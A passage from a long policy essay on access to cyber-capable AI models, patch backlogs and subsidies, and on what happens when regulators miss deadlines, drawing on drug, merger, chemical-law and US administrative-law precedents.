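| Flagged by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Maintainers had fixed between 8% and 17% of the vulnerabilities reported to them, depending on which of Anthropic's two later counts is right. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but the numbers come from Anthropic.

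Some of the gap is less alarming than it looks. In May, Anthropic said that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw is made public, and that it was probably missing fixes released without an advisory. The first reason explained less of the gap by the time Garrity looked. Many of the findings are also less serious than Mythos estimated, and leaving a minor bug unfixed does little harm. Among flaws in the ledger with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

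The remaining explanation is that maintainers can't keep up. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Giving maintainers more access to Mythos would mostly add to their backlog of unpatched bugs.

Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for enterprise customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at the time, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can fix its own code without waiting for a volunteer. The keystone argument therefore seems strongest for suppliers with paid engineers, but it gives little support for restricting the model, since the weaker public one was enough to produce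 those patches. Anthropic did not report how serious the vulnerabilities were.

In October, after some open-source projects asked for everything the model found, including unreviewed results, Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings and suggested patches to maintainers who opt in. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*, notes that the reports arrive sooner but may contain inaccuracies. Maintainers no longer have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they must check the findings themselves, so the service suits a well-staffed project better than one run by a single person in the evenings.

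Some systems stay vulnerable even after someone has written a patch. Power plants and waterworks run on controllers and industrial networks that stay in service for decades. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often cannot take this equipment offline to update it, so known flaws can stay open for years. Other systems have no vendor. If a former employee wrote the script that moves records between two hospital databases, only someone inside the hospital can scan it.

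Anthropic concedes much of this. When it announced its October program for infrastructure, it wrote that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic (2026) added that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. The new program still works through other companies. Its 11 founding partners are consultancies, security firms and equipment makers, and none is a water or power utility. Starting with these companies makes sense because they know the equipment, but it again leaves utilities dependent on suppliers.

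### CISA and the allies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, had as strong a claim to early access as any defender. Proponents of the keystone argument name it specifically. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, about nine weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House on June 17.

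Security requirements don't seem to have been the main obstacle. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at several agencies complained that they had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it. OpenAI was not offering its equivalent, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to US agencies in April either, although it was discussing this with them. The accounts of CISA's access rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has shown that the delay let an attack through. But CISA lost nine weeks, a large part of a head start that may last only four to seven months, even though it had more influence in Washington than any hospital does.

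Allied governments have gained access mostly through direct talks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were part of the June expansion. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure, and in November it gave NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, 2026). A ministry or an alliance can arrange a meeting with OpenAI, but ordinary foreign hospitals and utilities have nobody to arrange one for them, and there is no public count of how many have access.

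Access obtained this way can also disappear. The June directive showed that allied users could lose a model overnight, as the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers and vetting, but it worries about what happens when companies and the US government settle access between themselves as a matter of national security. It expects three consequences.

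One risk is fragmentation. Each developer sets its own access tiers, and some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have been given. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the US executive order with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model. Another risk is that countries outside the US are excluded, which may push them to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. The last risk is capture. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone, which leaves it little leverage. Being named a trusted partner is also worth money, which gives the developer some incentive to comply.

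The exclusion argument looks somewhat overstated now that NATO and Ukraine have been offered access. The worry about capture has held up better, since the federal framework remains secret. RUSI also raises a concern that applies to every defender discussed here: attention to the most advanced models can crowd out basic measures such as sound authentication and resistance to phishing, which a hospital can work on without anyone's approval.

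### What the subsidies pay for

OpenAI has committed $1 billion, which it hopes recipients will use within six months. Divided among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces it had already approved, that would be $500,000 each. At a more plausible $50,000 each, OpenAI would need 20,000 recipients, ten times as many, so the target gives it a reason to approve applicants faster. Its priority list includes water systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks. The list doesn't name hospitals, but OpenAI mentions health systems among the defenders it wants to reach.

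Organizations must apply for credits on a separate form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which asks what they protect and how credits would help. The form states that submitting it does not guarantee funding, model access, or a particular timeline. A hospital outside Daybreak therefore has more paperwork to complete before the subsidy can reduce its costs.

Anthropic's commitments are smaller, and most take the form of credits for using its models:

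| Commitment | Form | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, April | Usage credits | Glasswing partners and other participants |
| $4 million, April | Cash donations | Open-source security organizations |
| Up to $15 million, June | Cyber defense program | State, local, tribal and territorial governments |
| $35 million, August | Claude credits | Organizations that help open-source maintainers |

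The $35 million fund starts with a few large pilot grants, as Anthropic explained in August. A maintainer benefits, without applying, if one of the chosen organizations decides to work on their project. This is a sensible way around the application problem for widely used software, but it doesn't help obscure projects. The government program had signed up California and Texas by its launch, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, and by October Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states. Constantin reports that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing in the new infrastructure program.

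Free credits cover the part of the cost that is easiest to measure and perhaps the least important. Suppose a hospital scans its systems using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). At the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the scan costs $3,750. Suppose also that the application takes 20 hours of staff time and fixing what the model finds takes 400. At an assumed $75 an hour, that adds $31,500. Credits would then pay for about 11% of the total, and the hospital would still need 420 hours of staff time.

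Training and hands-on help address more of that. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose members include thousands of utilities, public hospitals, schools and other public bodies. The pilot will teach a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders to check findings and arrange repairs. It could also make it easier for members to learn about the program, since they would hear of it from a body they already trust. But the announcement describes help with using Daybreak and doesn't mention help with getting access to it.

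In the Pennsylvania experiment, information alone raised enrollment by five percentage points, and information plus help with the form raised it by 12. At the same 20 hours per application and $75 an hour, paying someone to complete applications for 10,000 small hospitals and utilities would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of what OpenAI has committed.

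## What happens when a deadline passes without a decision

A hospital that applies still needs an answer. If Anthropic misses its response target, the application stays pending, because Anthropic has no lapse rule, meaning a rule that sets the outcome when a deadline passes without a decision. Legislators have written lapse rules for drug trials, mergers, service businesses and chemicals, and some of those regimes have decades of records.

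### Approval, refusal, extension or transfer

If an application is approved when the deadline passes without a decision, a reviewer has to act in time to stop an applicant but can let a harmless one through by doing nothing. This is efficient when the reviewer can sort applications quickly, but it also rewards anyone who can overload the reviewer. A criminal group could send an access program hundreds of applications in the hope that a few would still be unread at the deadline.

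If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, criminals gain nothing by flooding the queue with applications. But a reviewer who fears blame for a bad approval can then refuse a hospital's application without reading it, just by letting the deadline pass.

Extending the deadline gives the reviewer the least reason to decide, because the file stays open. It is also the usual outcome when nobody has written a rule for missed deadlines.

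Under a transfer rule, a reviewer who doesn't decide by the deadline can lose the decision to someone else. In England, if a council doesn't decide a planning application within the limit, normally eight weeks, the builder can appeal to a national inspector, who decides in the council's place. This gives a council that cares about the result a reason to decide on time, though a council facing an unpopular decision may be glad to let the inspector make it.

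### Drug trials, mergers and European services

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files its plans with the FDA and may start 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. FDA regulations list the permitted grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable risk of injury and too little information to judge the risk. Officials can impose a hold by telephone and then have up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Once a hold is in place, the default reverses, and the company cannot start until the FDA lifts it, even if the agency is late in answering.

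A trial can't start on the FDA's silence alone, because an ethics board also has to approve it. A first trial exposes only a small number of people, who have agreed to the risk. The company can't sell the drug to the public until the FDA expressly approves it.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may close the deal. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents, in which case it ends 30 days after the companies comply. This happens in only a few percent of mergers. Sometimes the buyer withdraws and resubmits its filing to give officials another 30 days, hoping to avoid a long investigation.

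The agencies can still sue over a merger after it closes, even if they let the deadline pass without objecting. In August 2021, facing a surge of filings, the FTC began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation was still open and that they would merge at their own risk. The letters gave the FTC a way to cope with too few staff, but companies lost much of the certainty that the deadline was meant to provide.

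The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 applies a similar rule to many businesses that need a permit, though it excludes some sectors, such as healthcare and transport. An authority must set and publish its response time in advance. It may extend that time once, with reasons, and if it still has not answered by the end, the business is authorized. The response time starts only when the application is complete, so an authority can delay the start by asking for another document.

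Member states may choose a different rule for missed deadlines if they have an overriding reason of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. A government that licensed hacking tools could probably rely on that exception, because an attack would harm people who had no part in the licence application.

| Regime | Usual limit | Result of silence | Who must act to change it |
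|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | 30 days | The trial may start | The FDA |
| US mergers | 30 days | The companies may close the deal | The FTC or Justice Department, by suing |
| EU services | Published in advance | The business has its permit, with exceptions | The authority |
| English planning | Eight weeks | The builder may go to an inspector | The builder |
| US chemicals before 2016 | 90 days | The company may sell the chemical | The EPA |
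| US chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | The chemical stays off the market | The EPA |

### How Congress reversed the default for chemicals

The US chemicals law is the best comparison, because the same agency has worked under both defaults. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it made a new chemical. The agency could extend the period to 180 days for good cause. If it imposed no restriction by the deadline, the company could go ahead. Freedhoff (2026), who ran the EPA's chemicals office until January 2025, told a Senate committee that the old law let the agency restrict a chemical but did not require it to formally determine the chemical's risks.

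The old default gave companies little reason to test their chemicals. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. A company could expect to reach the market in 90 days without test data, and unfavorable data might give the EPA grounds to intervene.

In June 2016, Congress reversed the default but kept the 90-day limit. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before it can go on sale. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency had previously made findings on about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from review, so the change multiplied its workload by about five.

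If the EPA misses that limit, it must still make a finding, and the chemical stays off the market in the meantime. The agency must also refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that companies often agree to let the agency run past even 180 days. They have good reason to agree if the alternative is a restrictive order based on an incomplete file.

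### What happened to delays

GAO (2023) found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time in reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, citing the same audit, reports that the EPA completed 1,163 such reviews and that between 53% and 90% of them took 181 days or more.

The earlier record was better, though the best-known figures come from AFPM, a trade group for fuel and petrochemical makers. It claims that the EPA completed 65% of its reviews on time in 2016 and 95% within 180 days. Congress changed the law midway through 2016, which makes that year an imperfect baseline.

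On April 1, 2025, the EPA had 427 notices open. In fiscal year 2024, it had received 192 valid notices and closed 216. If it kept closing them at that pace, it would need almost two years to clear the open notices, even if no more arrived. To answer all of the 2024 notices within 90 days, it could have had only about 47 open at a time.

Applicants cause some of the delay. Of the 427 open notices, 55 were waiting for information from the company and 81 for the company to sign an order, together almost a third. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) blames industry for most delays. But the other 291 notices were still with the EPA, more than it had closed in the previous year. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, has since counted 416 of 453 chemicals past the 90-day limit and 307 past a year.

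The EPA told GAO that it missed deadlines mainly because it had too few staff and other resources. In a later report, from January 2025, GAO also found a management problem: the program had no systematic process for tracking and improving its own performance. Under either explanation, missing a deadline had little consequence for the EPA, because it was the companies that had to wait.

### What the EPA found, and whether anyone was safer

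The affirmative-finding rule has rarely led to an outright ban. The EPA's figures for selected fiscal years show how it has disposed of the notices:

| Fiscal year | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Blocked, at least until testing | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 |
| 2019 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 |
| 2023 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 |
| 2024 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 |
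| All, June 2016 to April 2025 | 777 | 1,001 | 23 | 466 |

A federal appeals court later threw out nine of the ten blocks from 2024. Withdrawals are 20 times as common as blocks, and they are hard to interpret. A company may withdraw because it expects a refusal, or because its customer has given up waiting.

Excluding withdrawals, the EPA allowed 22% of chemicals without restrictions in 2017, 77% in 2019 and 19% in 2023. The statute and its lapse rule were the same in all three years, so the agency's policies under different administrations must explain much of the swing. The swing is larger than most effects one could attribute to the 2016 reform.

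AFPM claims that the EPA deemed about 20% of submitted chemicals an unreasonable risk before 2016 and about 85% today. The comparison is misleading because before 2016 the agency mostly made findings only when it wanted to intervene, and many of today's restrictions rest on a finding that the information was insufficient rather than a finding that the chemical is dangerous.

When the default changed, the EPA also had to do more work on each chemical and look at more of its possible uses. In October 2018 it raised the standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000, and valid notices fell from 413 in fiscal year 2018 to 202 in 2019. A witness quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's summary of a 2026 congressional hearing blamed the EPA's reviews for driving innovation abroad, noting that the agency received only 154 notices in 2025. The timing suggests that the higher fee contributed to the decline.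 Fewer notices should also have made the deadline easier to meet, which makes the continued delays look worse.

No official figures compare the harm from chemicals that reached the market before and after the reform, so its effect on safety is unknown. Restrictions on 1,001 chemicals have probably prevented some exposure, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* warns that delay could protect existing chemicals from competition by potentially safer new ones.

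Express approval also does not guarantee a strict review. Woodruff testified at the same 2026 hearing that the EPA had approved the "overwhelming" majority of new chemicals since the reform. She included exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. Such exemptions let low-volume products skip the full review, but the EPA still has to grant them.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

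The EPA has tried to work faster without a new lapse rule. It amended its regulations in December 2024 to reduce delays. In August 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had gone from completing 15 risk assessments a month for low-volume exemptions to completing 53. Yet the number of open cases, including exemptions, barely changed, from 564 in April 2025 to 571 on June 1, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). The firm expected the agency to keep missing its 30-day limit for low-volume exemptions for the rest of the year.

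Industry wants Congress to change what happens when the EPA misses a deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* suggests either a second deadline, by which the EPA would have to decide using the information it had, or automatic approval when the agency fails to act. A second deadline could also hurt applicants, because an agency forced to decide with little information may refuse approval.

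The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), a Republican proposal, took a milder approach. Its new-chemicals part would require the head of the EPA to explain every missed deadline in writing, without delegating the task. The agency would have to assign staff to a notice within ten days and meet the company within 30, and companies could suspend a review for at most 180 days. By the industry's count, 416 chemicals were overdue, and each would have required an explanation. That might embarrass the agency into hiring more reviewers, or the administrator might just issue the same explanation every time.

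The Senate followed in February with its own draft, which Borst (2026) described in *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill* as a lengthy set of changes. At a hearing in March, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) heard that the draft would match the length of each review to the complexity and risk of the submission, so that familiar chemicals could be reviewed faster than novel ones.

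Congress passed neither draft. As the midterm elections approached, it postponed the amendments and extended the EPA's authority to collect TSCA fees only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). After Democrats won both chambers, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not change the substance of the law (2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). The fee authority also lapses by default, so if Congress does nothing, the EPA loses money that helps pay for the reviews it is already late in finishing.

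### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Besides the risk of delay, a deadline may lead reviewers to rush their decisions. The best evidence on this comes from drug approvals.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 its goal was to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still cannot be sold, but the agency risks Congress deciding that it has broken the agreement and ending the fees.

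In a March 2008 study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. Severe problems meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

The FDA objected that the data had mistakes. Carpenter admitted the team had omitted "four or five" black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records were missing many more. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. The corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

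Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The argument over a handful of warnings mattered because a simple comparison would no longer have been statistically significant if four of the 13 had been counted as drugs without problems.

A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Priority drugs had a six-month deadline, and one still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply.

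The team then followed 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, the team suggests that officials cut short the final discussions about labels and how to manage a drug's risks.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would make late approvals look worse even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for each drug's disease, novelty and priority, and they got similar results when they compared these drugs with ones that were approved after similar review times before deadlines existed. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the data and obvious missing variables, and after correcting for both they found no robust or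 statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also responded to the 2008 study for the agency, so both sides were already involved in the debate.

The evidence that reviewers bunch decisions around deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that bunching causes harm. Reviewers bunch decisions even around dates with no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found surges of approvals at the ends of months and years, and more safety problems among the drugs approved then. In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, they estimated that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. That range is very wide, and the estimate assumes that haste caused the safety problems.

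They propose spreading approvals more evenly, or putting some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second look before final approval. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a drug deadline may do more good than harm if it gets useful treatments to patients sooner.

None of these studies tested automatic approval when a deadline passes. An FDA official who runs out of time can miss the deadline and keep the drug off the market. If missing the deadline put the drug on sale, the official could not choose a late decision over a hasty one.

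### De Mooy's proposal for AI models

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days to review an AI model but has no rule for a review that is unfinished by then. AI policy consultant De Mooy proposed one in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (August 2026). She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, but she would set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model. To restrict the model for longer, officials would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state their basis for using it.

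Under her proposal, every review would end in one of five ways:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay while officials wait for more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

Officials would explain each result in writing, citing published standards and making only narrow redactions for national security. The developer could appeal to another government authority.

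She would keep the tests secret but publish the thresholds that trigger a review. The government did this with encryption for decades. Exporters knew the key length at which the rules applied, although officials' methods stayed classified.

The framework is voluntary, so release is already the formal default. But a developer that fears an export directive may wait for permission anyway, as the events of June suggest. De Mooy's rule would set a date after which the government had to cite a legal power or stop asking the developer to wait.

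The time limit would have made little difference in June. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 and the controls on Anthropic's models each lasted less than three weeks, and Fable 5 was already on sale, so a rule about review before release would not have covered it. The duty to give reasons would have mattered more. OpenAI could have asked why a particular customer was missing from the list. Lutnick named a legal authority in his letter to Anthropic, but De Mooy's standard would also have required him to explain the evidence.

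Her proposal would therefore remedy the weakness of the release default in June, when officials could object without disclosing what they knew. Such a system can work quickly. Under the drug-trial rule, the FDA can impose a hold by telephone and write up its reasons later. De Mooy does not say whether officials could do the same with a model. They probably should be able to, because a reviewer who finds a serious danger on the last afternoon needs to stop the release before writing a legal memorandum.

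### If the reviewer is too busy to object

The strongest objection to release by default is that an understaffed reviewer might not finish testing a dangerous model before the deadline, and the model could then be released without any official having decided that it was safe. The EPA's record makes this a serious worry. If silence had meant approval from 2017 through 2022, and the agency had worked no faster, more than 1,000 of its 1,163 completed reviews would have ended with the chemical already on the market.

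However, the agency would not have worked in the same way. Before 2016 it set most chemicals aside early and focused on the ones that worried it, and a reviewer of AI models could do the same.

Suppose five models arrive each month, one in 20 is dangerous, and the staff can finish two full reviews a month. Suppose also that a full review always detects the danger. Over a year, 60 models arrive, three of them dangerous, and the staff review 24. A quick screen of every model could flag 80% of the dangerous ones for full review.

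| Rule | Dangerous models released in a year, on average | Models waiting at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Release at the deadline; staff choose models at random | 1.8 | None past the deadline |
| Release at the deadline; staff screen all models first | 0.6 | None past the deadline |
| No release until a full review is complete | 0 | 36, about 34 of them harmless |

If the staff reviewed the waiting models in order, the newest would wait about 18 months. Attackers are likely to have an equivalent open model within four to seven months, so a review after 18 months would protect few people from the capability.

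Whether a longer review is worth the wait depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. In the earlier example, 1,000 defenders each lost $2,000 for every week without access, so another eight weeks of review would cost them $16 million. If one unreviewed model in 20 is dangerous, release at the deadline is better only if a dangerous release does less than $320 million of harm. Screening lowers the share of dangerous models to one in 60, which raises the break-even figure to $960 million. Critics of release by default can reasonably answer that a model able to break into power grids might do more harm than either figure.

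The bounded delay on De Mooy's list of outcomes is a partial reply, since an overworked reviewer could order one. The model would then be released by default only if nobody managed to write even a short justification for more time. The delay would need a firm limit, because chemical companies keep agreeing to extensions to preserve the EPA's goodwill, which they depend on, and an AI developer that wants to stay on good terms with the federal government might agree just as readily.

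Hiring more reviewers would be a more direct solution, and the government could charge developers fees to fund it. User fees helped the FDA hire reviewers and shorten its reviews. But the EPA still misses its deadlines, even though its fee revenue has grown 14-fold since 2016, by AFPM's count. An agency that depends on fees may also become reluctant to upset the companies paying them.

The objection is hardest to answer for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them if officials find a danger after the deadline. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model, much as the FTC can sue after a merger has closed. A rule could therefore allow hosted release when the deadline passes without a decision, but require a reviewer's express approval before the weights are released. The federal framework reportedly exempts cheaper open models from review, which is almost the opposite approach.

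Some people would end release by default. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the government should have to determine whether a frontier model is safe before the public gets it, since it already checks many other products first. This would remove the risk that a model is released because the government did not decide in time. It would also repeat the 2016 change to chemical regulation, when Congress required a finding on every product, kept the old deadline and gave the agency about five times as much work.

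## Who answers for a decision that is never made

A hospital still waiting for an answer might want a court to order one. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people sue a federal agency that harms them, including through a "failure to act". But courts are much less willing to review an agency's inaction than its actions. The act also doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI.

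### When an agency chooses not to enforce the law

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to put warnings on the drugs' labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The agency had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff using them might not cause a quick and painless death. The FDA's commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had jurisdiction, and said that even if it did, it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

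An appeals court ruled for the prisoners, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in favor of the FDA. Eight of the nine justices joined an opinion holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

The Court reasoned that an agency has limited staff, so it must consider whether a case is worth pursuing and likely to succeed, as well as whether someone broke the law. The agency can judge its own priorities better than a court can. An agency that does nothing usually isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property. When it does act, a judge has something definite to examine. The justices also compared an agency's choice not to act to a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect, which courts have long declined to review.

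The Congressional Research Service stresses in *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* that this is only a presumption, which Congress can overcome by telling the agency when to act. Under one labor law, for example, the labor secretary "shall" sue over a union election if he finds probable cause of a violation, and the Court had earlier let a union member challenge his refusal to sue. The justices also left open what would happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its duties.

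Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption was a mistake. He would have let courts review a refusal to enforce like any other decision. They would defer to an agency that gave a sensible reason, as the FDA had. He noted that the APA often requires an agency to explain why it denied a written request, which gives a judge something to review even when the agency took no action.

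For AI models, *Chaney* mostly protects officials who let a release go ahead. If a hospital asked the Commerce Department to block a model with weak safeguards and the department declined, the hospital would have to overcome *Chaney*'s presumption against review before a judge would consider its argument. A company that was denied a license would not normally face that obstacle, because the APA counts a license denial as an agency action.

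### What a court can order an agency to do

The Supreme Court set the main limits on suits over an agency's failure to act in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to keep possible wilderness areas suitable for preservation. An environmental group sued because the bureau was letting people drive off-road vehicles in such areas in Utah. The group relied on a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets courts compel action an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

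The Court ruled unanimously against the group. It held that a court can compel an agency to act only if the action is discrete and the law requires it. Congress had given the bureau a goal but had left it to choose the means, so a judge who ordered it to meet the goal would have ended up supervising how it managed the land. The group also pointed to the bureau's land-use plans, but the Court saw these mostly as statements of what the bureau hoped to do if it had the money and nothing more pressing to do.

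Even when an agency has a discrete duty, a court can order it to act but cannot dictate what it decides. In 1996 Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. The Supreme Court explained that a judge could have ordered the FCC to issue those rules promptly but could not have dictated their content. A chemical company that sues the EPA over a missed 90-day deadline can likewise win, at best, an order to decide, and the EPA can then decide against the company.

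A rural hospital could not sue for the help with frontier models promised in the June 2 executive order, because the order rules out such suits. Even if it could sue, it would have a weak case under this test, because the order's phrase "where appropriate" leaves officials to decide when to help.

### How long is too long

Agencies often have no fixed deadline and take a long time to decide. *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (Edwards, 1984), an opinion of the federal appeals court in Washington that lawyers call TRAC, set the standard test for such delays. In July 1979, consumer groups petitioned the FCC to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The FCC had capped AT&T's return at 10%, and the company's 1978 return was between 9.89% and 10.22%, depending on the method of calculation. The FCC collected comments by the end of 1979 and then did nothing for almost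 five years, though it twice told a congressman that a staff recommendation was coming soon.

Judge Harry Edwards drew six considerations from earlier cases:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court should consider what other work would suffer if the agency hurried.
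- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

A hospital waiting on an agency could rely heavily on the third and fifth points, but the fourth would probably hurt its case. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the same court refused to order the FDA to speed up its review of Barr's generic drugs, even though the agency had missed a deadline set by Congress. An order would have moved Barr ahead of the other applicants and delayed them.

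Some courts apply the six-factor test only when Congress set no deadline, and are readier to order action when it did. Lawyers can also disagree about whether an agency's inaction is a delay or a decision not to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* gives the example of federal health officials who announced that they would not enforce certain insurance requirements for at least a year. A court would probably treat this as a decision not to enforce, even though it sounds like a delay, and that would make it much harder to challenge.

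In TRAC, Edwards did not decide whether five years was too long, because the FCC promised to move quickly. The court gave the agency 30 days to name dates for its decisions, told it to report on its progress every 60 days after that, and kept the case open.

These remedies are too slow for access to AI models. Edwards quoted an earlier ruling that a reasonable time for setting telephone rates meant months, or occasionally a year or two. Defenders may have a head start of only four to seven months. Under a schedule like the FCC's, a hospital that won its case would have received only three progress reports from the agency by the end of seven months.

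### Refusing a petition

People can also ask an agency to write a new rule. In the Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental groups challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency claimed that it had no authority to regulate them and that doing so would be unwise even if it did.

The Court held that judges can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, although they should be highly deferential. It distinguished *Chaney* because agencies refuse petitions for rulemaking less often than they decline to enforce a law, those refusals tend to depend on legal questions rather than facts, and the agency must explain them publicly.

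Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to judge whether the gases contributed to air pollution that endangered people. Instead, it cited voluntary programs, the president's negotiations with developing countries and the drawbacks of a piecemeal approach. Five justices decided the case on that explanation, finding that the reasons had nothing to do with the question Congress had asked. The EPA could decline to answer if the science was too uncertain to judge, but it would have to say so.

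Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting for four justices, thought the case did not belong in court. He argued that climate change harms everyone and that people who want the government to address it should turn to Congress and the president.

The majority sent the matter back to the EPA for a decision based on lawful reasons. It did not order the agency to regulate cars, or even to find that the gases were dangerous. The EPA made that finding in December 2009, ten years after the original petition.

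| Case | What the plaintiffs wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| *Heckler v. Chaney* | Action against execution drugs | No review of the refusal |
| *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* | Protection from off-road vehicles | No order to act |
| TRAC | A decision on refunds | Target dates and progress reports |
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* | Limits on emissions from cars | A new decision by the same agency |

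### The case for asking more of agencies

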